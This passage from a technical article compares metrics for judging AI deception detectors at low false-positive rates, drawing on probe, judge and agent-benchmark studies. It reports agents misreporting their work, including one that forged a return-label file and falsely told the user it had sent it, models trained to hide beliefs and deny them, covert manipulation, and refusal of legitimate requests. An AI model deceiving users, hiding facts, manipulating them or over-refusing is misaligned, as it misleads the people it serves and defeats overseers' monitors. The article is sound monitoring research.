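| Recall at 0.1% FPR, either test set | 0.6% | 22% | 62% |

On the balanced test set, PR AUC barely distinguishes the detectors, so a researcher who tested on equal numbers of lies and truths, as Hopkins and colleagues did, could easily overlook a hundredfold difference in recall at an FPR of 0.1%. When lies are one in a thousand, PR AUC separates the detectors clearly. Recall at a fixed FPR separates them equally well on both test sets, apart from sampling error.

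The disadvantage of a fixed limit is that it ignores how a detector performs just above it. Suppose a detector catches nothing up to an FPR of 1% but every lie at 1.1%. Its recall at 1% FPR is zero, and so is its partial AUC up to that limit. Yet at a prevalence of one in a thousand, its precision at a 1.1% FPR is 8%, compared with 5% for the detector with σ = 1 at a 1% FPR, and it catches twice as many lies. PR AUC would reflect this performance. A reader could also see it on the full ROC curve with logarithmic axes, which Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to publish alongside any single recall figure.

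## The case for starting from the costs of errors

Anyone who reports a partial AUC or the recall at one FPR has to choose a limit. A fourth group of researchers argues that this choice should depend on the costs of the two kinds of error. In their view, the area under a curve can't show whether a classifier is worth using, because that depends on how much harm a missed lie does compared with a false alarm. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) made this complaint about medicine, where researchers typically judge diagnostic models by accuracy measures that ignore clinical consequences.

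### The best threshold

Suppose that a missed lie costs C_miss, a false alarm costs C_FA, and correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost per output is

cost = π × (1 − TPR) × C_miss + (1 − π) × FPR × C_FA

Loosening the threshold slightly raises recall by ΔTPR and the FPR by ΔFPR. This saves π × ΔTPR × C_miss and adds (1 − π) × ΔFPR × C_FA. The ratio ΔTPR / ΔFPR is the slope of the ROC curve, which is usually steep at strict thresholds and flattens as the threshold loosens. The operator should therefore keep loosening until the saving no longer exceeds the added cost, which happens where

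slope = ((1 − π) / π) × (C_FA / C_miss)

*Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) derives the same condition from the score distributions. The costs affect the best threshold only through their ratio, so doubling both doesn't change it.

For the hypothetical detector with a ROC AUC of 0.95, the slope at threshold t is e^(dt − d²/2), where d is 2.33. The best threshold is therefore

t = d/2 + ln(slope) / d

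If one output in a thousand is a lie and a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the required slope is 999/100, or about 10, and t is 2.15. The table gives results for several cost ratios, assuming 1,000 lies among a million outputs. The last column compares the total cost with the cost of flagging nothing.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | FPR | Recall | Precision | Lies caught | False alarms | Cost saved |
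|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 4% | 66% | 35 | 18 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.08% | 21% | 20% | 207 | 837 | 12% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 57% | 3.5% | 569 | 15,700 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 88% | 0.7% | 878 | 122,400 | 76% |

When a miss and a false alarm cost the same, two-thirds of the flags are correct, but the detector is hardly worth running. When a miss costs as much as 100 false alarms, more than 96% of the flags are wrong, but the detector reduces the cost of errors by 41%. An operator who required 50% precision in that case would reduce it by only about 7%.

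Flagging at a given threshold is better than flagging nothing whenever precision is above C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss). Precision must exceed 50% when the two costs are equal, but only about 1% when a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm.

Choosing the threshold with the highest accuracy leads to the first row of the table. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that accuracy is the special case in which both errors count equally. They used a language model to help survey papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024, and accuracy was the most common metric at two of them.

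### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin's method expresses the cost ratio as a threshold probability, p_t, which is the lowest probability of disease at which treatment is worthwhile. The net benefit of a test on n patients is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p_t / (1 − p_t)

A p_t of 5% means that leaving a disease untreated is 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment, as *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains. Conversely, if missing a cancer does four times as much harm as an unnecessary procedure, p_t is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%.

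Net benefit is measured in units of true positives. When a miss costs 100 false alarms, p_t is 1/101, and the detector in the table has a net benefit of 0.000569 − 0.0157/100, or about 0.00041. That is equivalent to catching 412 of the 1,000 lies with no false alarms. Flagging nothing has a net benefit of 0, flagging everything has a net benefit of −0.009, and a perfect classifier has a net benefit of 0.001, which is the prevalence. The 41% in the table is the detector's net benefit divided by the prevalence.

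At the best threshold, p_t is also the probability that an output scoring exactly at the threshold is a lie. In this example that probability is 1%, while the precision of all the flags is 3.5%. At the threshold, the operator accepts about 100 false alarms to catch one more lie, compared with an average of 28 per lie over all the flags.

Some researchers set p_t by asking about this trade-off directly. In *Determining the Target Population That Would Most Benefit from Screening*, a study of liver disease, p_t depends on how many patients a clinician would test to get one correct diagnosis. Someone who would accept ten biopsies to find one case of cirrhosis has a p_t of 10%. A team that reviews a model's outputs could ask how many more outputs it would be willing to read to find one more lie.

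### The clinical critique

The economist Manski (2026) attacks ROC analysis more broadly in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*. He writes that he knows of no use of the ROC curve "that coherently informs clinical decisions".

His argument starts with a clinician who must choose between monitoring a patient and treating the patient aggressively. If the treatment makes the disease less severe but doesn't prevent it, treating is better when the probability of illness is above

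harm of treating a healthy patient / (harm of treating a healthy patient + benefit of treating an ill one)

This is p_t again. The clinician knows the test result and needs the probability of illness. Recall and the FPR give the probability of a positive test result for someone already known to be ill or healthy, so Manski considers them irrelevant to the decision. He prefers predictive values, such as precision.

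Manski also objects to judging a model by the average squared error of its predicted probabilities. An error in a predicted probability affects the patient only if it leads to the wrong treatment, and then the harm depends on how much worse that treatment is. The same objection applies to ROC AUC, because most of the area comes from thresholds no operator would use.

The critique is persuasive about ROC AUC but too strong about the ROC curve itself. An operator who knows the prevalence and the costs can use the slope of the curve to find the best threshold. Manski himself accepts the usual conversion of recall and FPR into precision at a known prevalence, if the two rates hold for the patients in question.

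He adds that prevalence is often hard to measure, and he has studied how to calculate bounds on predictive values from bounds on prevalence. Suppose we know only that between 0.05% and 0.2% of outputs are lies. At an FPR of 1%, the hypothetical detector's precision is between 2.4% and 9.1%. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, flagging is worthwhile anywhere in that range, because precision stays above 1%.

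### Hand's charge against ROC AUC

Hand's objection is that ROC AUC makes a hidden assumption about costs, and that the assumption changes from one classifier to another. Each threshold on a smooth ROC curve that steadily flattens is the best one for some cost ratio, so an average over thresholds is also an average over cost ratios. Hand showed that if we draw thresholds from the classifier's own scores, and give each threshold the cost ratio for which it is best, the expected cost is

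2π(1 − π) × (1 − ROC AUC)

in units where the two costs add up to 1. Ranking classifiers by ROC AUC is therefore equivalent to ranking them by this expected cost. But the weight on each cost ratio depends on the distribution of the classifier's scores. Hand calls this incoherent, because the relative harm of the two errors is a property of the problem and can't depend on which classifier someone happens to test. He compares it to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then deciding who is taller by comparing the numbers.

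The differences can be large. With one lie per thousand outputs, half of the hypothetical detector's weight falls on cost ratios above about 15,000 to 1, and less than 2% falls on ratios below 100 to 1. For a detector with a ROC AUC of 0.80 under the same normal model, half of the weight falls on ratios above about 2,000 to 1.

Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same distribution of cost ratios for every classifier. It takes the cost at the best threshold for each ratio, averages these costs to get L, and compares L with the average for a classifier that scores at random, L_max:

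H = 1 − L / L_max

H is 0 for random scores and 1 for a perfect classifier. Hand tried it on two simple models of bank customers. The first had a ROC AUC of 0.567 and an H of 0.038, and the second had a ROC AUC of 0.591 and an H of 0.035. The first model was better by H, and the second was better by ROC AUC. Both models were close to chance on a small dataset, so the example shows that the two measures can disagree, but not how often they do.

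Researchers who don't want to choose a distribution can use a default. Hand's original default centred on equal costs, which is a poor fit for rare events. Hand and Anagnostopoulos revised it in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012), after hearing from researchers whose data had prevalences as low as 0.032%. Their example is card fraud, where a false alarm may cost little more than a phone call but a missed fraud can cost thousands of dollars. Under the new default, the most likely ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm is (1 − π)/π, where π is the prevalence. This ratio is 999 to 1 when one output in a thousand is a lie.

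The new default still fits this case poorly because it is so spread out. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it puts only about 2% of its weight on ratios where a miss is at least 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and 83% on ratios below 10 to 1, where the hypothetical detector saves little. Hand and Anagnostopoulos recommend that researchers who have a rough guess at the costs use it, and their formula lets researchers set how tightly the distribution clusters around that guess.

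### A reply to Hand

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the incoherence comes from assuming that the operator always uses the best threshold. They consider this too optimistic because the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on the next. They instead set the threshold to the score of a randomly chosen output and separately draw the cost ratio from a uniform distribution. Expected cost still falls linearly as ROC AUC rises, and neither choice favours a particular classifier.

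The reply shows that ROC AUC can be a coherent average of costs, but the operator it describes ignores costs when setting the threshold. Using a random output's score as the threshold flags half of all outputs on average, or 500,000 in a million, which an operator looking for 1,000 lies would not do. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) later gave the more practical advice to set thresholds using whatever is known about costs and prevalence, and then compare expected losses.

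Flach and colleagues also point out that Hand's criticism doesn't affect ROC AUC as a measure of ranking. They add that H is a variant of an older measure, the area under the cost curve, and that Hand's original default distribution was no less arbitrary than a uniform one.

### A fixed number of reviews

Some teams can read only a limited number of flags. If reviewers can read 500 a day, the operator should send them the 500 highest-scoring outputs, and the classifier's value depends on how many of those are lies. The fraction that are lies is the precision at the review budget, which researchers call Precision@K, with K equal to 500 here.

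Flores and colleagues show that, with K fixed, precision, recall and net benefit all rank classifiers in the same order. Each extra lie among the 500 replaces a false alarm, so all three improve together.

The three hypothetical detectors from the previous section all have a ROC AUC of 0.95 but differ in σ, the spread of the scores they give to lies. Suppose each scores a million outputs a day, including 1,000 lies.

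| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies among the top 500 | 2 | 145 | 454 |
| Precision at the review budget | 0.4% | 29% | 91% |

A test of this measure has to flag the same share of outputs as the deployed system, which is 0.05% here. Flagging the top 500 outputs in a test set of 10,000 would flag 5% of them, so the test would measure precision at a much looser threshold.

A review budget also implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. For the detector with σ = 1, the first output below the cutoff has about a 15% chance of being a lie, so stopping there makes sense only if a miss is no more than about six times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the team should read about 16,000 flags a day. Precision among the top 500 is still the right way to compare classifiers for the existing team, but it can't show whether the team is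 large enough.

### When the costs are unknown

The main objection to this approach is that nobody knows the costs. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, which uses net benefit, concedes that in most applications the profit from a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one are unknown and impossible to measure. Honesty classifiers have the same problem, since a lie may do no harm or may hide a failed payment.

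Even a rough range for the cost ratio can be enough to choose between classifiers. The next table assumes that one output in a thousand is a lie. It shows the fraction of the cost of flagging nothing that each of the three detectors saves at its best threshold.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 12% | 53% |
| 100 | 17% | 41% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 76% | 80% |

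A team that is sure the ratio is between 10 and 500 can choose the detector with σ = 2, because it saves the most throughout that range. At ratios above about 1,000, the detector with σ = 0.5 is best. The range can also rule out a detector. The detector with σ = 0.5 has a ROC AUC of 0.95, but its recall is never more than 17 times its FPR, so at this prevalence it isn't worth using unless a miss is more than about 59 times as bad as a false alarm.

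A decision curve makes the same comparison by plotting net benefit against p_t. The range of p_t has to suit the problem. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a study of screening for opioid misuse, plots p_t from 5% to 50%, which corresponds to treating a miss as 1 to 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Covering ratios from 10 to 1,000 would require p_t from about 0.1% to 9%.

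To get a single number, Flores and colleagues average the cost over only the plausible range of cost ratios. They developed this measure because the Brier score, the average squared error of predicted probabilities, had been criticized for giving weight to cost ratios that no clinician would accept.

If we know the cost of a miss only to within a wide range, the best threshold remains uncertain. For the detector with σ = 2, the best threshold flags about 1,100 outputs in a million if a miss is as costly as 10 false alarms, and about 58,000 if it is as costly as 1,000. Uncertainty about prevalence has the same effect, because the slope rule multiplies the cost ratio by the odds that an output is honest. When lies are rare, overestimating the prevalence tenfold moves the threshold as far as overestimating the cost of a miss tenfold.

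## Does ROC AUC predict detection at low false-positive rates? Evidence from deception detectors

The three hypothetical detectors with a ROC AUC of 0.95 caught 16%, 50% and 75% of lies at a 1% FPR. But their scores were invented, and real detectors with a high ROC AUC may usually have high recall at a low FPR too. We can test this with two studies from 2026, which report both measures for the same detectors.

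The test needs a prediction to compare with the results. The earlier model of two normal distributions with equal spread supplies one, because its two formulas combine to give recall at any FPR from ROC AUC:

recall = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(ROC AUC) − t)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ and t is the threshold for the chosen FPR, which is 2.33 for 1%. The formula predicts a recall at 1% FPR of 13% for a ROC AUC of 0.80, 30% for 0.90, 50% for 0.95 and 72% for 0.98. If measured recall is far from the prediction, ROC AUC was a poor guide to it.

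### Agents that misreport their work

AgentDecept, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, uses simulated everyday applications for email, shopping, payments and music. Each of its 477 tasks has one of six kinds of pressure, such as an order from an apparent authority, a corrupted file, or a notice that threatens the agent's future eligibility. Each task also has a matching version without the pressure. An honest response is always possible, because the agent can tell the user what went wrong.

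In one task, the user asked the agent to return a cabinet and forward the email with the return label to a friend, but the label attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user that it couldn't read the attachment. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent got the higher score for completing the task, so task scores can't be used to judge honesty.

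The labels come from an auditor, a language model (Gemini 3.8 Flash) that reads the whole record of a run. It first extracts the agent's claims, what the agent observed and what it disclosed. It then checks each claim against what the agent could have known when it made the claim. The auditor judges each run three times and recognizes three types of deception:

- Falsification is an explicit claim that the record contradicts.
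- Concealment is leaving out an important fact the agent already knew, in a report that should have disclosed it.
- Equivocation is evasive wording about a problem the agent had already seen.

An agent that fails at a task and reports the failure faithfully counts as honest.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a probe for each type, using a method from *Probing the misaligned thinking process of language models*, a 2026 paper by Zhou and colleagues. They fed the finished transcripts to GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, and trained logistic regressions on its activations. Even when they tested the probes on Gemini's runs, the activations came from GLM as it processed Gemini's transcripts. The results therefore show whether deception in the text can be detected from GLM's activations, but not whether it can be detected from Gemini's own.

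The table compares measured recall with the normal model's prediction. The combined detector raises an alarm if any of the three probes does.

| Detector | ROC AUC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 2% FPR | Recall at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification probe, measured | 0.979 | 19% (7 of 37) | 57% (21 of 37) | 100% (37 of 37) |
| Falsification probe, predicted | 0.979 | 71% | 79% | 89% |
| Combined detector, measured | 0.943 | 18% (7 of 39) | 36% (14 of 39) | 74% (29 of 39) |
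| Combined detector, predicted | 0.943 | 46% | 57% | 72% |

At the strictest threshold, the falsification probe catches about a quarter as many lies as its ROC AUC would suggest. At the loosest, it catches every lie, which is more than predicted. Recall can't rise above 100%, so the whole gap between the probe's ROC AUC of 0.979 and a perfect 1 comes from stricter thresholds, which are the ones an operator would want when lies are rare. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a high ROC AUC doesn't guarantee high recall under a strict limit on false alarms.

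The comparison with the normal model is only approximate, and recall is uncertain because it is based on 37 positives. FPR and recall also can't go straight into the formula for precision, because FPR is the share of neutral turns flagged and recall is the share of deceptive trajectories flagged. False alarms add up over a trajectory, which averages 16 turns.

### Similar ROC AUCs, different recall

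Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, count recall and FPR in the same unit. They trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to detect deception, awareness that a situation is high-stakes, and sycophancy (here meaning agreement with a user's false belief). Each behaviour had five probes. Two used the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and three were logistic regressions. Probes of the same type differed in how they pooled the tokens.

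The deception probes were trained on true facts, each preceded by an instruction to be honest or deceptive. Bajwa and Poesio tested them on two datasets not used in training. In the smaller one, with 54 examples, the honest and deceptive answers have identical wording and only the instructions differ. In the larger one, with 742 examples, a character with a motive to lie answers honestly or deceptively. Together, the datasets contain 398 deceptive and 398 honest answers.

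| Probe | ROC AUC, familiar data | ROC AUC, unfamiliar data | Predicted recall at 1% FPR | Measured recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, last token | 0.948 | 0.696 | 5.5% | 3.3% |
| Difference of averages, mean of tokens | 1.000 | 0.679 | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.996 | 0.571 | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| Logistic regression, mean of tokens | 1.000 | 0.722 | 6.8% | 7.5% |
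| Logistic regression, learned weights | 1.000 | 0.685 | 5.0% | 5.5% |

The best probe catches 30 of the 398 lies and the worst catches 7. If 1% of outputs were lies, their precision would be 7% and 1.8%, compared with 1% for flagging outputs at random.

ROC AUC was enough to anticipate the low recall here, because the formula predicts recall this low for every probe. The near-perfect ROC AUCs on familiar data are misleading. A low-FPR metric measured on the same data would probably have been just as misleading, so changing the metric doesn't remove the need for unfamiliar test data.

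ROC AUC was less reliable for the high-stakes probes. Two of them had almost the same ROC AUC on familiar data (0.968 and 0.962, with overlapping confidence intervals), but at a 1% FPR, one caught 342 of 500 high-stakes prompts and the other caught 199. The normal model predicts about 308 and 286.

The next table covers all five test sets for which Bajwa and Poesio report recall at a 1% FPR. The last column gives the rank correlation between ROC AUC and recall across the five probes, calculated from their figures. A value of 1 means the probes rank in the same order on both measures, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

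| Test set | ROC AUC | Predicted recall at 1% FPR | Measured recall at 1% FPR | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, unfamiliar | 0.57 to 0.72 | 2% to 7% | 2% to 8% | 0.8 |
| High stakes, familiar | 0.89 to 1.00 | 26% to 92% | 31% to 94% | 1.0 |
| High stakes, unfamiliar | 0.69 to 0.77 | 5% to 10% | 2% to 7% | 0.1 |
| Sycophancy, familiar | 0.93 to 0.98 | 40% to 68% | 60% to 87% | 0.7 |
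| Sycophancy, unfamiliar | 0.80 to 0.88 | 13% to 25% | 2% to 20% | 0.9 |

On four of the five test sets, the probe with the highest ROC AUC also has the highest recall at 1% FPR, or close to it. On unfamiliar high-stakes conversations, the probes' ranking by ROC AUC is almost unrelated to their ranking by recall. A correlation over five probes is imprecise, and some probes differ by less than a percentage point of recall, but the results support using ROC AUC as a reasonable first filter among probes tested on the same data.

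ROC AUC is a worse guide to how high recall will be. The best sycophancy probe by ROC AUC scored 0.976 on familiar data and caught 86% of sycophantic replies at a 1% FPR. AgentDecept's falsification probe had a slightly higher ROC AUC but a recall of 19%, though its FPR was counted per turn. On unfamiliar sycophancy data, all five probes had lower recall than the formula predicts, and four of them had a recall of about 5% or less when the predictions were 13% to 21%. Overestimating recall is the more worrying error because deployment usually involves unfamiliar data.

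Bajwa and Poesio use ROC AUC as their main metric. They argue that ranking is what matters for monitoring and that no fixed threshold is comparable across probes or datasets. The second point is a good reason not to report accuracy at a fixed score. It isn't a reason to avoid recall at a fixed FPR, because each probe's threshold then comes from its own scores on honest outputs.

### Thresholds set on other data

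An operator has to set the threshold before seeing the outputs it will apply to. Cooney and colleagues set the thresholds of their probes and their follow-up-question classifier so that each flagged 1% of ordinary Alpaca completions. They then tested the detectors on lies from models they had instructed to lie and from 13 models they had fine-tuned to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman, and to deny it when asked.

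Their main text gives median ROC AUC and median balanced accuracy. Since balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and 1 − FPR,

recall − FPR = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1.

The last column of the table uses this formula. The Apollo probe, named after Apollo Research, averages its scores over the tokens of a reply.

| Detector | ROC AUC, instructed lies | ROC AUC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Recall minus FPR, trained lies |
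|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 4 points |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 30 points |
| Unrelated follow-up questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0 points |

On trained lies, the Apollo probe and the probe on the "did you lie?" answer have the same median ROC AUC. But at the thresholds set on Alpaca, the Apollo probe flags lies hardly more often than honest answers, while the other probe flags lies much more often than honest answers.

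The Apollo probe's low recall may not be due to a poor upper tail. Its scores may be lower on questions about hidden beliefs than on everyday instructions, in which case almost none would exceed the threshold, however good the ranking. A threshold based on honest answers to similar questions could then recover some of the lost recall. But with a ROC AUC of 0.75, the normal model predicts a recall of only about 8% at a true 1% FPR, so there may not be much to recover.

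The fourth detector, a transcript judge that reads the model's reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. Cooney and colleagues attribute this partly to how they verified that the models held the hidden beliefs. They discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, which favours a judge that reads the reasoning.

A coding error can also miscalibrate the threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who introduced the Apollo probe in 2025, reported a recall of at least 96% at a 1% FPR. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled over all the honest responses. The method as described used the 99th percentile of the responses' average scores. With that correction, recall fell to 73.2%. The original threshold must have been too low, so that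 it flagged more than 1% of the honest responses. ROC AUC doesn't use a threshold, so this error would not have changed it. That is an advantage when readers can't check the calibration.

### Judges that answer only yes or no

Some detectors have no adjustable threshold. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested language models as judges of "hidden intentions", meaning covert attempts to steer a user's beliefs or actions. Its ten categories include commercial manipulation, emotional manipulation and false claims of authority. The test set had 4,000 prompts, 400 per category, and half of the responses contained the hidden intention.

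Each judge read a prompt and a response and gave a yes-or-no verdict. In one setting the judge was told which category to look for, and in the other it was told only to look for manipulation in general. Srivastav and colleagues consider the second setting more realistic because an auditor can't list every kind of manipulation in advance.

The table gives the average FPR and miss rate (1 − recall) for five judges. The precision columns come from applying the earlier formula to those averages.

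| Judge | Knows the category? | FPR | Miss rate | Precision at 50% prevalence | Precision at 10% | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 0.10 | 0.12 | 90% | 49% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.19 | 0.20 | 81% | 32% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 0.10 | 0.27 | 88% | 45% | 7% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | No | 0.04 | 0.40 | 94% | 63% | 13% |
| o3 | No | 0.03 | 0.52 | 94% | 64% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | No | 0.66 | 0.02 | 60% | 14% | 1.5% |

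Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses contain a hidden intention. GPT-4.1, told exactly which category to look for, would flag 88 of them along with 990 harmless responses, so about 8% of its flags would be correct. If only one in 1,000 responses contained a hidden intention, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

Srivastav and colleagues show the same decline within single categories. GPT-4.1 detected excessive caution, such as refusing legitimate requests, with 99% recall and 82% precision on the balanced set. Those figures imply an FPR of about 22%, so precision would be 19% at a prevalence of 5% and about 4% at 1%.

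The judges' F1 ranking on the balanced test set is also misleading when hidden intentions are rare. When the judges didn't know the category, o3 had the lowest F1 score of the ten models in the main comparison (0.57), and a version of DeepSeek-R1 had the highest (0.79). At a prevalence of 1%, o3's precision would be about 14% and DeepSeek-R1's about 4%, because o3 raises far fewer false alarms. But o3 misses half of the hidden intentions, so it is the better choice only for an operator who cares more about false alarms than misses.

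Better instructions had a similar effect. Srivastav and colleagues gave three judges the definitions of all ten categories at once, and F1 rose for all three.

| Judge | F1, general instruction | F1, all ten definitions | Precision at 1% prevalence, general instruction | Precision at 1% prevalence, all ten definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 6.9% | 3.8% |
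| o3 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 14% | 5% |

With the definitions, all three judges missed fewer hidden intentions but raised more false alarms. GPT-5.4's miss rate, for example, fell from 0.27 to 0.18, while its FPR rose from 0.10 to 0.21. A developer who chose instructions by F1 on the balanced set would adopt the new ones, but precision would then fall if hidden intentions were rare.

Srivastav and colleagues call the results a best case because every manipulation in the test set is overt and fits in a single response. But the FPRs may be somewhat too high. Each response is labeled for only one category, so a judge that correctly notices a second kind of manipulation can be marked as giving a false positive. The judges also had to answer yes or no. Confidence scores from 0 to 10 would let an operator choose a stricter threshold, but the yes-or-no results don't show how much recall would remain.

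### How widely the share of lies varies

The precision of any of these detectors depends on how often the monitored model deceives. AgentDecept gives an idea of how much that rate varies, because nine models attempted the same tasks. The last column shows the precision the hypothetical detector with 50% recall and a 1% FPR would have on each model's runs, if those two rates stayed the same across models.

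| Model | Deceptive runs, of those with a clear verdict | Rate | Precision of the hypothetical detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 472 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 405 | 1.7% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 of 466 | 2.1% | 52% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 29 of 465 | 6.2% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59 of 466 | 12.7% | 88% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 66 of 465 | 14.2% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62 of 414 | 15.0% | 90% |
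| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 77 of 468 | 16.5% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 114 of 459 | 24.8% | 94% |

With the same detector, 94% of flags would be correct for one model and none would be correct for another. Precision measured on Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore a poor predictor of how many false alarms the detector would raise on Claude Opus 5.

The rates are uncertain. The auditor gave no clear verdict on 72 of GPT-6 Astra's 477 runs. Even if every clear verdict is correct, the true share of deceptive runs could be anywhere from 1.5% to 17%. The tasks also deliberately put agents under pressure, so deception may well be much rarer in ordinary use.

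Small changes to a task can also affect how often a model deceives. Zhang and colleagues took 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had deceived the user after receiving a notice from an apparent authority at the start. When they moved the notice two turns later, the auditor found deception in 12 of 23 runs. Some of this drop would have occurred even without moving the notice, because they had picked tasks on which the model had already deceived and its behaviour varies from run to run.

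### Questions that suit ROC AUC

Moustafa and colleagues ask what a model's activations encode, and one of their results shows why ROC AUC suits that question. They tested probes on part of Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025), a collection of lies by open-weight models. In these examples, a model denies knowing how to perform a hazardous task, although it has shown elsewhere that it knows how.

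Five kinds of probe, trained on other lies, had ROC AUCs between 0.12 and 0.19, far below the chance level of 0.5, so they usually gave honest answers higher scores than lies. Kretschmar and colleagues had found a similar value, 0.12, with a different model. A probe trained on half of these examples, using activations from a follow-up question, had a ROC AUC of about 0.95 on the other half. The activations therefore contained information that separates the lies from the honest answers, but the direction learned from other lies pointed the wrong way.

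Recall at a 1% FPR would have hidden this reversal. It would be near zero for a probe with a reversed signal and about 1% for a probe with no signal, a difference too small to detect with a small test set. An operator would reject both probes, but a researcher would want to know that reversing the first probe's scores gives a ROC AUC above 0.8. The operator couldn't reverse the scores in deployment, because the same probes ranked some other kinds of lie in the right direction.

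ROC AUC is also convenient for comparing judges whose scores have different scales. Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *DECOR*, use it for this purpose. Their method breaks the context of a response into single facts and gives each fact a weight w from 1 to 3 for its importance. A language model then scores how far the response omits, distorts, avoids or obscures that fact. The average of those four scores is m, and the response's overall score is

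deception index = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

A threshold on this index has no natural equivalent for a judge that combines separate scores for a model's reasoning and its actions. ROC AUC avoids the problem because it depends only on the ranking of the responses.

Cai and colleagues tested six methods, all using GPT-4o as the underlying model, on 600 responses that human experts had labelled. DECOR had the highest ROC AUC, at 0.935, followed by CoT Red-Handed at 0.931. Asking GPT-4o whether the response was deceptive gave 0.899. The differences were larger on 47 longer conversations, where DECOR scored 0.654, the best alternative scored 0.597, and two methods scored below 0.4.

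A ROC AUC below 0.4 is enough to reject a method for those conversations at any FPR. The difference between 0.935 and 0.931 is much less informative. DECOR ranks only one more pair correctly in every 250, and changing the underlying model moved its ROC AUC between 0.875 and 0.974. Two of Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes probes differed by only 0.006 in ROC AUC, but one caught 143 more of the 500 positives than the other. A team choosing between DECOR and CoT Red-Handed for a monitor that may flag only 1% of honest outputs would therefore need to measure the recall of both at that FPR.

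## Can a very low false-positive rate be measured?

The case for judging classifiers at very low FPRs depends on being able to measure their performance there. In a test with 500 honest outputs, only five score above the threshold for a 1% FPR. The test can't show an FPR of 0.1%, because each false positive adds 0.2 percentage points to the measured rate. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), a study of detectors for deliberate disturbances in industrial plants, handles these steps by reporting recall at the loosest threshold that keeps the FPR within the limit.

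### How many honest outputs a test needs

Suppose a classifier flags none of m independent honest outputs. If its true FPR were α, the chance of that result would be (1 − α)^m. When this chance is 5% or less, we can say with 95% confidence that the FPR is no higher than α. The test therefore needs

m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

honest outputs, which is roughly 3/α. Epidemiologists call this approximation the rule of three, according to *Sample Size for Pilot Studies and Precision Driven Experiments* (2017), and use it when they find no infected animals in a sample.

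The rule gives only an upper limit. To estimate the FPR itself, a test has to produce some false alarms. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a planning formula for this. If the margin of error is to be a fraction r of the FPR, then

m ≈ 4 / (r² × FPR)

Multiplying both sides by the FPR shows that the test needs about 4/r² false alarms, however low the FPR is. That is 16 for a margin of ±50%, 64 for ±25% and 400 for ±10%.

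| FPR | Honest outputs needed to certify it, with no false alarms | Honest outputs needed to estimate it to within a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1,280 |
| 1% | 299 | 6,400 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 64,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 640,000 |

A smaller test can leave precision almost unknown. Suppose a classifier flags one of 1,000 honest outputs. Its measured FPR is 0.1%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%. If its recall is 50% and one output in 1,000 is a lie, its precision could be anywhere from 8% to 95%. A PR curve has the same problem, because its precision at that threshold depends on the same false alarm.

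Even very large tests produce few false alarms at the strictest thresholds. When Berlin tested a credit-card fraud detector, 13 of 139,315 legitimate transactions scored above the threshold meant for a 0.01% FPR. The measured rate of 0.0093% is close to the target, but its confidence interval runs from 0.0050% to 0.0160%.

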